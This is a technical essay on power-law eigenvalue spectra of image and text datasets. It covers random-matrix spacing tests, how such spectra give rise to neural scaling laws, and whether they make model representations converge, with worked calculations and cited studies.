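| Density of gaps of size s | (π/2)s·exp(−πs²/4) | exp(−s) |
| Gaps below a tenth of the average | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Average r | 0.536 | 0.386 |
| K at τ = 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 |

With 50,000 samples each, FMNIST and CIFAR-10 matched the GOE on all three measures. Levi and Oz had only one full covariance matrix per dataset, so they couldn't compute error bars. As a check, they drew 40 subsets of 1,000 images from FMNIST and combined the ratios, which improved the fit.

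### How many samples it takes

Levi and Oz also measured how quickly these properties appear as the sample size M grows. They tracked how far r was from its GOE value, and how far the fitted α and the whole covariance matrix were from their values for the full dataset. The errors in r and α fell roughly as 1/M and levelled off at about M = d, or one sample per feature. That is 784 images for FMNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, far fewer than either dataset contains.

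The Shannon entropy of the spectrum settled at around the same sample size. To compute it, Levi and Oz divide each bulk eigenvalue by the sum of them all, treat the results as probabilities p, and sum −p log p. A bulk with only two eigenvalues, 8 and 2, would have an entropy of 0.50, compared with a maximum of 0.69 if they were equal. Strongly correlated data have lower entropy because a few modes hold most of the variance. Real and generated data with the same α had the same entropy, but this is hardly independent evidence, because the entropy depends only on the shape of the spectrum.

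Estimating the exponent reliably takes far less data than estimating the modes. For Gaussian data with M samples, the typical sampling error of an eigenvalue is about √(2/M) of its size, while in a power-law spectrum the gap between the ith eigenvalue and the next is about (1 + α)/i of its size. With 784 samples and α = 1/4, the error is 5%, which exceeds the gap from about rank 25 onwards. Beyond that rank, the sample modes are mixtures of neighbouring population modes, although the slope of the spectrum is already accurate.

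### Noise passes the same tests

The spacing results can't identify anything special about natural data, because uncorrelated noise also matched the GOE in Levi and Oz's own experiments. *Persistence diagrams of random matrices via Morse theory* (2026) reports the same match for 200 Wishart matrices made from pure noise. Levi and Oz nevertheless present the results as a discovery about natural data in their summary for general readers, which describes shared statistical "fingerprints" and datasets that behave like chaotic systems.

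The spacing tests can't even detect whether features are related, since the generated power-law data also pass and their features are independent by construction. Levi and Oz acknowledge on the ICML poster that real covariance matrices converge to the GOE class "independently of the global spectrum". The tests therefore add no evidence for a power law.

The GOE gaps most likely come from sampling. In an exact power law with α = 1/4, the gaps shrink so smoothly that the ratio of neighbouring gaps near rank 100 is about 0.98, compared with 0.536 for the GOE. Levi and Oz found that the population eigenvalues of their generated data also did not match the GOE. The covariance of 1,000 samples from the same distribution did match it, so in their model random sampling creates the GOE statistics.

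This doesn't prove that the same is true of photographs, whose population eigenvalues might themselves have GOE gaps. Levi and Oz leave the question open, naming strong correlations and sampling noise as the two possible explanations. Existing datasets are too small to settle it. With 50,000 samples, the typical error of an eigenvalue is about 0.6%, while the gap at rank 300 is about 0.4%. Reducing the error to a tenth of that gap would take more than eleven million images, and FMNIST has 70,000.

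None of these tests examines the eigenvectors (modes), and Levi and Oz say that the interplay between eigenvectors and eigenvalues deserves further study. This matters for any argument about whether models learn the same directions. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) gives one reason for caution. Linear models fitted to separate subsets of CelebA rapidly became alike, mainly because a few coarse modes had large eigenvalues and were easy to recover.

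### A stricter test of the power law

A straight line on a ranked plot is a fairly weak test. The rank of an eigenvalue is a running count of the eigenvalues at least as large, and running counts smooth over local surpluses and shortages. The density of eigenvalues shows them directly. Aaron Hillman, a postdoctoral physicist at Caltech, used it to test several datasets in a blog post, *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?*

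If the i-th population eigenvalue is proportional to i^−(1+α), the number of eigenvalues above t is proportional to t^(−1/(1+α)), and their density falls as t^(−1−1/(1+α)). Hillman put this density, with a cut-off at small t, into Silverstein's equation to compute what a sample from exact power-law data should look like. He checked the method on artificial data with α = 0.5. The differences between prediction and data scattered evenly around zero, as chance errors would.

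Raw CIFAR-10 did much worse. Its largest eigenvalues follow a power law, but the smaller ones decay more like a geometric sequence, and the eigenvalue density fits the theory very poorly. The finite number of images can't explain the mismatch, because Silverstein's equation already accounts for it.

Hillman then passed the images through a random feature map. He multiplied each one by a random matrix to get 10,000 numbers and replaced the negative ones with zero, an operation called ReLU that is common in neural networks. The density now closely matched a power law with α of about 0.22 or 0.23. (Hillman writes the whole exponent as α, so his values are 1.22 and 1.23.)

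MNIST fitted poorly even after the same treatment. Its covariance matrix has only about 711 non-zero eigenvalues, although each image has 784 pixels and there are 60,000 training images. The shortfall is at least partly due to border pixels that are blank in every image.

For text, Hillman used 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from WikiText-2, gave each token a vector and applied ReLU. The fits were good, with α of 0 for vectors of length 8,000 and −0.02 for length 4,000. These values are close to the −0.06 that Enoch and Dohmatob's word frequencies imply for the same text. Each token's vector enters the covariance as often as the token occurs, so the text result may again largely reflect Zipf's law.

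### Why a random layer improves the fit

The improvement after ReLU could mean that the images already had a power law that the raw pixels obscured, or that the random map helped create it. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) provides the mathematics for assessing both explanations, and each is partly true.

Their theorem covers Gaussian data with α above 0, a random matrix, and a polynomial in place of ReLU. If the polynomial has degree p, the j-th eigenvalue after the map has the order of

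(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^(1+α)

This is the original power law with the same exponent and a slowly varying logarithmic factor. The case p = 2 shows where the logarithm comes from. Squaring a mixture of modes produces products of pairs of modes, and the product of modes i and j has variance proportional to (ij)^−(1+α). About X log X pairs have ij ≤ X, whereas only X single modes have i ≤ X. The product with variance X^−(1+α) therefore has a rank of about X log X, and rewriting X in terms of that rank gives the formula.

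Products also extend the power law. A thousand modes form about half a million pairs, so products of the larger modes can add eigenvalues smaller than any in the original spectrum. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) had already reported this in ReLU experiments on both artificial and natural data, where the power law continued beyond the number of input features with a slightly lower exponent.

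The same mechanism would also flatten a tail that wasn't a power law. If single modes decayed exponentially, the number above a threshold exp(−L) would grow in proportion to L, and the number of pairs above it as L². The ranked products would therefore fall more slowly than exponentially. A random map should produce some of the improvement Hillman saw for any data with a fast-falling tail. His good fit supports theories that assume a power law in a network's features, but it is weaker evidence for a power law in the images themselves.

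Paquette and colleagues also measured the spectrum of CIFAR-10 at several layers of untrained and trained networks. Between ranks 11 and 200, the spectrum at every layer was close to a power law. The exponent α was 0.35 for the raw images and 0.40, 0.46 and 0.53 for the last layers of three trained networks with different architectures. The spectrum therefore keeps its form through a network, but the exponent changes with the architecture and the training.

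### The oscillations that remain

The good fits still leave a pattern. After the ReLU map, the density of small CIFAR-10 eigenvalues swings above and below the prediction at regular intervals on a logarithmic scale, with one cycle for roughly every tenfold change in the eigenvalue. Hillman found similar swings in the text data and perhaps in MNIST. He suggests discrete scale invariance, in which a pattern repeats only when its scale changes by certain fixed factors. A function with this property is

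f(x) = x^(−a) · [1 + A sin(2π log x / log b)]

which returns to the same power law each time x grows by a factor of b.

A hierarchy would produce such cycles because the levels of a tree are discrete. In the tree model of a spectrum, each level's eigenvalues are smaller than the previous level's by a factor of b^(1+α), where b is the number of branches at each split. With α = 0.22, a tenfold drop between levels would need six or seven branches. Hillman finds the idea more natural for language than for images. Only two cycles are clear, which is little evidence for a theory.

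Paquette and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian data with the same covariance through the same random ReLU map, and the two spectra agreed to within a few per cent. Gaussian data have no hierarchy beyond what their covariance contains. Unless the swings are smaller than that margin, they must therefore come from the raw covariance matrix or the map, not from higher-order structure in the images.

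### Why both results can hold

Levi and Oz report that CIFAR-10 closely matches their model, while Hillman reports that the same images fit a power law poorly. They tested different parts of the spectrum against different models.

Levi and Oz compare only the bulk, which for FMNIST is about 380 of the 784 eigenvalues and excludes the tail where a power law fails. Hillman's density is a count of eigenvalues over the full spectrum, so the many small ones affect it greatly. For CIFAR-10, ranks 11 to 200 contain only 6% of the 3,072 modes, yet under a power law with α = 0.35, the first 200 modes would hold more than 90% of the variance. A power law can therefore describe most of the variation in the images and still give the wrong density for most of the eigenvalues.

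The models also differ in the tail. Hillman's population spectrum is an exact power law down to its cut-off. Levi and Oz use the singular values of T, which follow a power law only approximately. With α = 1/4, c = 1 and many features, the singular values fall to about half the power-law value a third of the way down the ranking. Because their model's spectrum can bend downwards much as real spectra do, the model's success is not evidence for an exact power law.

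Other measurements show the same curvature. Paquette and colleagues obtained an α of 0.29 for raw CIFAR-10 from ranks 1 to 100, compared with the 0.35 from ranks 11 to 200, so the slope steepens toward smaller eigenvalues. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) finds that the spectrum of natural image patches follows a broken power law, with one slope changing to another, and then falls faster at high frequencies. Two parallel power laws about a factor of four apart still enclose the whole bulk. This is enough for a theory that needs only upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues, but not for one that depends on the exact exponent.

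The ten or so largest eigenvalues may need no separate explanation. Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, models each observed feature as a random mixture of hidden features whose variances follow a power law, with optional measurement noise. In simulations with α = 0.1, the leading hidden features appeared as isolated eigenvalues above a continuous bulk. Fleig calculates where these eigenvalues should lie and how much they should scatter, and proposes the model as a baseline for real data. A spectrum that departs from this baseline by more than the expected scatter would contain structure beyond a power-law hierarchy. The CIFAR-10 oscillations and the MNIST misfit are good candidates for this test.

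## How a power-law spectrum produces neural scaling laws

The power law in image spectra is only approximate, but the step from a spectrum to a scaling law doesn't need an exact one. Suppose a model reconstructs its inputs from the top n modes and ignores the others. Its average squared error is the total variance of the modes it ignores. If λᵢ = i^−(1+α), with α above 0 and no last mode, this is roughly the area under the curve beyond n:

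error(n) = λₙ₊₁ + λₙ₊₂ + … ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ x^−(1+α) dx = n^−α/α

The error is therefore a power law in the number of modes learned, with exponent α. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as many modes, which is 16 times as many when α = 1/4. If the eigenvalues only lie between two power laws that are parallel on a log-log plot, so does the error.

| Modes learned (α = 1/4) | Share of variance left |
|---|---|
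| 10 | 48% |
| 160 | 24% |
| 2,560 | 12% |
| 40,960 | 6% |

A power-law spectrum produces a scaling law in model size only if the number of modes a model can learn grows in proportion to its parameter count. On that assumption, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models would correspond to α = 0.076, a spectrum that falls only slightly faster than 1/i.

At α = 0 the sum diverges, so the error depends on the total number of modes d. The error after n modes is about ln(d/n), so each doubling of n removes the same amount of variance instead of the same fraction of what is left. With 50,257 modes, each doubling removes about 6% of the original variance. When α is below 0, most of the variance is in the tail. For the turbulent images, with α of about −2/3, a model would need the top 35% of modes to capture half the variance.

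Enoch and Dohmatob prove a similar result for a simple language model. They represent each word by a fixed random vector of length N and fit the best linear predictor of the next word. When the Zipf exponent is below 1, N has to grow in proportion to the vocabulary. If it grows more slowly, the error approaches that of a model that has learned nothing. Both of their text datasets have exponents below 1, but at around 0.94 these are so close to 1 that this limit would appear only with enormous vocabularies.

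### Why large modes come first

The sum doesn't explain why a model would learn the top n modes and not some other n. For linear models, gradient descent provides the reason. Let eᵢ be the error in the model's weight along mode i. With squared error, the loss is ½ Σ λᵢeᵢ², and its slope with respect to eᵢ is λᵢeᵢ. A step of size η subtracts η times the slope, which multiplies eᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. After t steps,

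eᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)^t eᵢ(0)

The two-pixel photographs had eigenvalues of 8 for overall brightness and 2 for contrast. With a step size of η = 0.1, each step multiplies the brightness error by 0.2 and the contrast error by 0.8. The brightness error falls below 1% of its initial value after 3 steps, and the contrast error after 21. The step size can't be much larger, because above 0.25 the brightness error would grow with every step. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits how fast every other mode can improve.

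With small steps, the time gradient descent takes to learn a mode is inversely proportional to the mode's eigenvalue. When α = 1/4, the hundredth mode takes about 316 times as long as the first. After t steps, gradient descent has learned roughly the first t^(1/(1+α)) modes, so the reconstruction error falls as t^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 1/4, this is t^(−1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as many steps.

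The same reasoning explains why Zipf's law is so awkward for gradient descent. At α = 0, mode i takes about i times as long as the first, so t steps leave ln(d/t) of a total of about ln d. Setting the remaining share to ε gives

t ≈ d^(1−ε)

which Kunstner and Bach derive rigorously for next-word prediction. Ignoring constant factors, a vocabulary of 50,257 words needs about 220 steps to remove half the error and about 17,000 to remove 90% of it.

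### Limits from parameters and from data

A real model has a limited number of training examples as well as a limited number of parameters. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* works out how these limits combine. Each data point has M hidden features, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a power-law spectrum, and its label is a random weighted sum of all of them. The model receives N random mixtures of the hidden features instead of the features themselves. It then fits the labels of T training examples by linear regression, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. In simulations with the best penalty, the error on new examples closely follows

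L = L₀ (1/N + 1/T)^α

where α is the exponent of the data's spectrum. N mixtures span only N directions, and T examples provide only T equations for the weights, so the smaller number determines how far down the spectrum the model can get.

Suppose that α = 1/4 and N = T. Doubling both multiplies the error by 0.84. Increasing N without limit while T stays fixed also multiplies the error by 0.84, and any further reduction requires more data. Increasing N and T together is therefore more efficient.

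The power law holds only while N and T are both well below M, because the spectrum has only M modes. It is unclear what corresponds to M in natural images or text. The regression also solves directly for the best weights, so the model has no scaling law for training time or computation. The model has a single exponent for parameters and data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured a different one for each. Later experiments on the language model Chinchilla, which used longer training on more data, found that the two exponents were equal.

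### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a power-law loss without using a spectrum. They assume that a network maps its inputs onto a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the inputs have features. The network then approximates its target separately on small cells of this manifold.

If the manifold has d dimensions, covering it with cells of width s takes about N = s^−d cells, and each needs a fixed number of parameters. Networks with ReLU units produce piecewise-linear functions. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight-line fit over a width s is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Substituting s = N^(−1/d) gives

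L ∝ N^(−4/d)

With 16 dimensions, the exponent is 1/4. Halving the width of the cells then takes 65,536 times as many parameters and reduces the loss sixteenfold. This would also explain why scaling laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes, since a modest gain in resolution requires a much larger network.

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with a known number of inputs. They estimated the dimension d from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in the trained networks, and the estimates were close to 4 divided by the scaling exponent. The match was poor for a GPT-type language model, whose exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while the measured value was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, in which 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent. The exponent can be higher if, for example, the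 target is a sum of separate functions of a few variables each, which is much easier to learn than its total dimension suggests. But such a loose bound isn't much use for predicting a language model's exponent.

The manifold account is compatible with the spectral one. The rank i of a wave with frequency k is proportional to k^d on a d-dimensional surface, just as it is proportional to k² in a photograph. If the variance of a wave falls as k^−(d+4), the eigenvalues fall as i^−(1+4/d), so α = 4/d.

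### How much of the scaling law belongs to the data

These derivations suggest that scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets, not models. On this view, natural data have almost endless detail, and any sufficiently expressive network learns features from the same spectrum, starting with the most valuable. A model ten times larger learns about ten times as many features, and each additional feature is less valuable than the ones before. Some of the evidence fits this view. Sharma and Kaplan point out that LSTMs, an older kind of language model, and transformers scale similarly over a large range of sizes, with losses that differ by a roughly constant factor.

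On this view, the data explain the general power-law form, but the coefficients also depend on the model, and a network whose architecture can't express the data's main structure may do worse than a power law. The view rests on the conjecture that nonlinear networks learn modes in broadly the same way as linear ones.

A more basic problem is that an eigenvalue measures how much a mode matters for reconstructing the input, which may not be the task. If the labels of the two-pixel photographs depend only on contrast, learning the brightness mode doesn't improve the predictions, even though that mode has 80% of the variance. In general, the error after learning n modes is the sum of λᵢwᵢ² over the remaining modes, where wᵢ is the target's weight on mode i. If wᵢ² falls as i^−b, the error falls as n^−(α+b). Two tasks on the same photographs can therefore have different scaling exponents, and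 calculating either exponent requires the labels as well as the covariance matrix.

### What feature learning and the optimizer change

The random-feature model trains only its final weights, whereas a neural network also changes its features. An exception is an extremely wide network in the lazy regime, where each weight barely moves and the features stay nearly fixed. Its training then depends on a fixed table, the neural tangent kernel, which shows how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Gradient descent learns the modes of this kernel in order of eigenvalue, largest first. The kernel depends on the architecture as well as the data.

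Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analyse a two-layer linear network that can rescale its features during training. Suppose that with fixed features the loss falls as t^−p, and with learned features as t^−q. If p is below 1, the features that help with the task keep growing, and they strengthen the kernel by a factor of t^(1−q). The effective training time is then t^(2−q) instead of t. Substituting this into the fixed-feature law gives q = p(2 − q), so

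q = 2p/(1 + p)

If p is 1 or more, feature learning can lower the loss but doesn't change the exponent.

For reconstruction with a power-law spectrum, p = α/(1+α), which is always below 1. When α = 1/4, p is 1/5 and q is 1/3. The next table applies the formulas of Bordelon and colleagues to this case, with computation proportional to model size times training steps.

| Resource | Increase needed to halve the loss, fixed features | Learned features |
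|---|---|---|
| Model size | 16 times | 16 times |
| Training steps | 32 times | 8 times |
| Computation | 512 times | 128 times |

The same data therefore produce different scaling laws for compute, depending on whether the network learns features. Feature learning doesn't change the scaling with model size, because the network can still only reweight the N features it started with. It also doesn't change the order in which the network learns the modes, because the growth of the kernel speeds up every mode together.

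Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on nonlinear networks. Some of these learned functions of an angle, made up of waves whose strengths followed a power law. The predictions were accurate when they changed the function being learned, and when they changed only the activation function, the nonlinear operation inside each unit. For a wave strength of 1/k at frequency k, the predicted q is 2/3 with ReLU but 2/5 with squared ReLU, so the exponent can't be a property of the data alone. The theory also fitted training on an enlarged, artificially generated version of MNIST. On a similar version of CIFAR, the loss first followed the prediction and then fell faster, so nonlinear networks must have some further advantage that the linear model leaves out.

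The optimizer also matters. Kunstner and Bach compared gradient descent with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, which is a standard optimizer for language models. Sign descent uses only the sign of the slope, so it moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. When words are one-hot encoded, the weights for rare words therefore move as fast as those for common ones, and learning speed no longer depends on the eigenvalue. On data that follow Zipf's law, the number of steps sign descent needs grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, which they estimate is a hundredfold improvement for typical vocabularies. Their experiments on OpenWebText agreed with the predicted scaling. But if word frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law, sign descent scales worse with vocabulary size than gradient descent does.

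### Learning order in diffusion models and deep networks

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise, provide a test of learning order outside regression. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) solves the training of a linear diffusion model exactly. At a noise level with variance σ², the weights along mode i approach their best values at a rate proportional to σ² + λᵢ. The model therefore learns modes with λᵢ well above σ² in order of eigenvalue, largest first, and learns modes with λᵢ far below σ² at nearly the same slow rate. When all noise levels are combined, the time the model takes to generate images with the right variance along a mode is roughly proportional to 1/λᵢ.

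This could explain why diffusion models often get the outline of a hand right and the fingers wrong, since fine details have low variance and training may stop before the model has learned them.

The inverse relation also held in deep nonlinear networks with fully connected layers. It did not hold in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. In those networks, many modes emerged almost simultaneously. This exception is serious because convolutional networks are a common choice for diffusion models. Wang and Pehlevan attribute it to the filters' small size, because in their theory, sharing weights across the image with full-width filters speeds up learning but doesn't remove the preference for large modes.

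Learning more modes doesn't always improve a model. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies the tangent kernel of diffusion models, which are trained on each image many times with different noise. The large eigenvalues belong to global features of the data. The repeated noising creates a separate group of very small eigenvalues, whose modes contain the noise added to individual training images. Gradient descent reaches these modes much later, and the model then begins to reproduce its training set. In experiments on CelebA, cutting off the kernel's spectrum at different ranks controlled whether the model generalised or memorised. A penalty on the small-eigenvalue modes also suppressed memorisation in networks that learn features.

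The starting weights also affect the learning order. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) study fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. Such a network can preserve similarities between inputs in a useful form only at one critical setting of its random starting weights. At that setting, the tangent kernel becomes exactly proportional to the correlations between the untrained network's outputs, so the network learns first along the directions in which its outputs already vary most. The theory covers only the lazy regime, in which features stay fixed.

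### Predicting a language model's exponent from its training text

The best evidence that data can determine a scaling exponent comes from language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of text to predict how quickly a model's loss falls with the amount of training text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them as n^−β, and the uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as n^−γ when the model can use the previous n tokens.

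A corpus of P tokens gives estimates of the correlations with errors of around P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n is therefore detectable only if n^−β is larger than this, which limits the useful context to about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Substituting this length into the law for uncertainty gives

L − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Doubling the useful context takes 2^(2β) times as much text and multiplies the excess loss by 2^−γ. The estimates of γ were 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on different amounts of each text. The slopes of the loss curves agreed well with the formula, although none of its parameters had been fitted to those slopes.

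The prediction depends partly on the networks, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible and Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the losses of trained transformers. Three kinds of transformer gave consistent values, which is reassuring. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach. The researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and fixed-kernel models, so the text determines the exponent only among architectures that can exploit the available context.

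The exponents β and γ describe how correlations and uncertainty decay over distance in text, not how the eigenvalues of a covariance spectrum decay. The one-hot spectrum of words has α of about −0.06, and under the residual-variance argument, that value gives no power law in the loss. The uncertainty about the next token after a long passage also depends on patterns among many tokens, which second-order statistics leave out. For language models, the data seem to largely set the scaling exponent, but through these decay rates rather than the ranked eigenvalues.

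## The argument that power-law data makes models converge

Theories of neural scaling laws describe how far down the spectrum of its data a single model gets. Applied to two models at once, they suggest that training on natural data makes representations converge. The strongest version of this argument has three premises:

1. The models train on data with the same covariance matrix.
2. Each model learns the modes of that matrix in order of eigenvalue, largest first.
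3. A larger model learns more modes.

Suppose a small model learns the top 10 modes and two large models each learn the top 1,000. The small model shares 10 modes with each large model, while the large models share 1,000 with each other. If the modes a model has learned determine its representation, larger models' representations should therefore match more closely in which inputs they place near each other, whatever the models' architectures.

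Two models that satisfy the premises learn the same modes whatever the spectrum, because the matrix is the same for both. The power law only ensures that there is always more to learn. If each eigenvalue were half the one before, the top ten modes would hold 99.9% of the variance, and larger models would have almost nothing left to learn. With a power-law spectrum and α = 1/4, the top ten hold only 52%.

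### Support for the premises

The first premise is safe for two samples from one source, since Levi and Oz found that the sample covariance settles at about one sample per feature. But real models train on different collections. The blog post *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), which describes its own account as "pretty uncertain", addresses this by positing "one true dataset" of all natural language, of which every existing dataset is a subset. However, a subset reliably has the same covariance matrix as the whole only if it is a large random sample. Court judgments and football reports, for example, are both subsets of natural language, but they probably vary most in different directions.

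The second premise has been proved for linear models trained by gradient descent, but it has known exceptions, such as convolutional diffusion models, which learn many modes at almost the same time.

The third premise holds exactly in random-feature models, where N features span N directions, but it is a conjecture for ordinary networks. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* compares a network to a telescope, with model size as lens size and training as exposure time. On this account, larger networks learn every mode faster and so learn more of them in a given training run. A falling loss curve is consistent with this account but doesn't show which modes a network has learned.

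No author seems to have published the conclusion that a power-law spectrum and greater scale together make representations converge, which is an inference from the premises. Simon and colleagues discuss shared statistics and similar representations together, and offer the shared statistics as a partial explanation for why one learning algorithm can handle such different datasets. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. Huh and colleagues conjecture that scale drives convergence, but towards a model of the reality behind the data.

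### The closest published theorem

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, prove the result closest to the missing step. They take two networks with the same architecture, each trained on a separate sample from the same distribution, and compare the k main directions in the weights of each layer. They assume that training sets these directions to the top k modes of the layer's inputs.

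The distance between two sets of k directions is 0 if they span the same space, and 1 if some direction in one is at right angles to everything in the other. For the first layer, the distance is, with high probability, at most

4ε/δ

where ε bounds the sampling error in the covariance matrix and δ is the gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next. The inputs to a later layer depend on what the earlier layers learned, so there the bound is

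(2/δ)(2ε + L·D)

where D is the distance at the previous layer and L measures how strongly a difference there changes the next covariance matrix. As the samples grow, ε shrinks to zero and the two networks come to agree at every layer.

The assumption about training is the weak point. Kaushik and colleagues say that proving it for broad classes of nonlinear networks is an open problem. Their theorem also uses neither model size nor a power law.

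A power law makes the guarantee weaker, because the theorem works best when the spectrum drops sharply after the k-th mode, and a power law has no sharp drop beyond the first few modes. Suppose the eigenvalues are i^−1.25 and each network has 50,000 training examples. The sampling error in the first eigenvalue alone is typically about 0.006, so ε can't be much smaller than that. The gap after the tenth eigenvalue is about the same. The bound for k = 10 is therefore about 4, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1. The bound is informative only up to about k = 5.

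The theorem also doesn't explain the same paper's main experimental finding. Kaushik and colleagues report similar weight directions across more than 1,200 networks, but many of these had trained on unrelated datasets, so they had no common covariance matrix to learn. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter more than other factors.

### Ten modes against a thousand

Even if all three premises are true, the usual similarity score would barely register the effect of scale. Suppose that one model has learned the top m modes of a dataset and another the top n, with m no larger than n, and that each mode keeps the eigenvalue it has in the data. The eigenvalue form of CKA then reduces to

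CKA = √(Sₘ/Sₙ), where Sₙ = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²

For eigenvalues of i^−1.25, S₁₀ is 1.322 and S₁₀₀₀ is 1.341. A model that has learned 10 modes and one that has learned 1,000 therefore have a CKA of about 0.99. If every learned mode had equal weight, the score would be √(10/1,000), or 0.1.

| Modes in the smaller model | CKA with a 1,000-mode model | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
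| 10 | 0.993 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

A power law thus makes global similarity high even at small scale, so further scaling can raise it very little. Two models of equal size would score exactly 1 however small they were, since they would have learned the same modes. For similarity between equal-sized models to rise with scale, the models must differ in some way that scale reduces, and the premises include no such difference.

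Adding such a difference isn't enough by itself to produce the trend. Suppose each representation also contains one private mode, unrelated to anything in the other model, with an eigenvalue of 0.9. The CKA is then Sₙ/(Sₙ + 0.81), which is 0.620 when the models share 10 modes and 0.624 when they share 1,000. Weakening the private mode would raise the score much more than learning more shared modes would.

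This calculation also lets us test the premises. The lowest possible CKA, between a model with one mode and a model with all of them, is 0.86 for α = 1/4 and 0.78 for α = 0. Yet *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a CKA of 0.61 between trained language models. A shortage of small modes can't explain a score that low, so either the models differ in some of their largest modes, or their representations don't keep the data's eigenvalues.

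Measures that are sensitive to small modes leave more room for scale. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is one, as a simple example shows. Suppose that inputs spread over about 10 units along the first mode and 1 unit along the second, and that three of them have these positions:

| Input | First mode | Second mode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 |

A model that has learned only the first mode puts B closest to A, at a distance of 0.1. Once the model also learns the second mode, B is about 1 unit away, so C is closest, at 0.3. The second mode has about a hundredth of the variance of the first, but it determines A's nearest neighbour. This happens often in large datasets because many inputs nearly match on the largest modes, so the smaller ones must separate them.

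If the argument holds, CKA should therefore show a weak trend with scale and the neighbour score a clearer one. Huh and colleagues found roughly this pattern. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) likewise describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the neighbour score. These findings support the argument only modestly, because the two scores differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern.

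### How many modes two samples have in common

The first premise concerns the population covariance, but a model is trained on only a sample. Two models with separate training sets will learn slightly different modes, and we can estimate the rank at which the differences become serious.

In the coordinates of the true modes, the population covariance matrix is diagonal. A sample of M Gaussian inputs adds random errors off the diagonal, and the error linking modes i and j has a typical size of √(λᵢλⱼ/M). For neighbouring modes this is about λᵢ/√M. The sample modes are thorough mixtures of the true ones once this error is as large as the gap between the eigenvalues, (1+α)λᵢ/i, which happens at

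i ≈ (1+α)√M

or about 280 for M = 50,000 and α = 1/4. Doubling this number takes four times as many samples.

This estimate is generous, because a mode mixes with all the others and not only with its neighbour. Jirak and Wahl (2018), in *Relative perturbation bounds with applications to empirical covariance operators*, provide a more careful calculation. To a first approximation, the expected share of the j-th sample mode that lies outside the true mode is

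(1/M) Σ λⱼλₖ/(λⱼ − λₖ)²

where the sum runs over all k other than j. For a power law this is roughly π²j²/(3(1+α)²M). With 50,000 samples and α = 1/4, it reaches a quarter at about rank 77. The errors in two independent samples add, so their versions of the 77th mode have a squared overlap of only about one half.

The theorem guarantees accurate modes only while j log j is below about √(M/log M), which means up to about rank 22 if the unspecified constant is close to 1. The two samples should therefore agree well on about the first twenty modes, moderately on the next several dozen, and hardly at all on individual modes by rank 280.

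This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the space spanned by the top modes varies much less between samples than the individual modes do. In the earlier example of four pixels in a ring, the waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both had an eigenvalue of 3. Any rotation of this pair within its plane gives two equally good modes, so different samples will produce different pairs, but the plane will be the same apart from a small error. Similarly, the space spanned by the top 50 modes changes only when they mix with modes outside the top 50, so mixing modes 40 and 41 has no effect on it.

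*Perturbation bounds for eigenspaces under a relative gap condition* (Jirak and Wahl, 2018) shows that for a power law, the total squared error of the top-k subspace is of the order of k² log k/M. The average error per dimension is therefore of the order of k log k/M, compared with about k²/M for the k-th mode alone. The next table gives first-order estimates for 50,000 samples and α = 1/4.

| Rank k | Share of the k-th mode lost | Share of the top-k subspace lost |
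|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 43% | 1% |
| 280 | nearly all | 2–3% |

Only the first row is within the range where both theorems apply, so the other three are rough. Still, separate training sets of this size would give two models nearly the same top-280 subspace, though many of the modes within it would differ. These differences have little effect on CKA, because rotating modes with nearly equal eigenvalues barely changes the similarities between inputs. Sampling is therefore not a serious obstacle to the argument.

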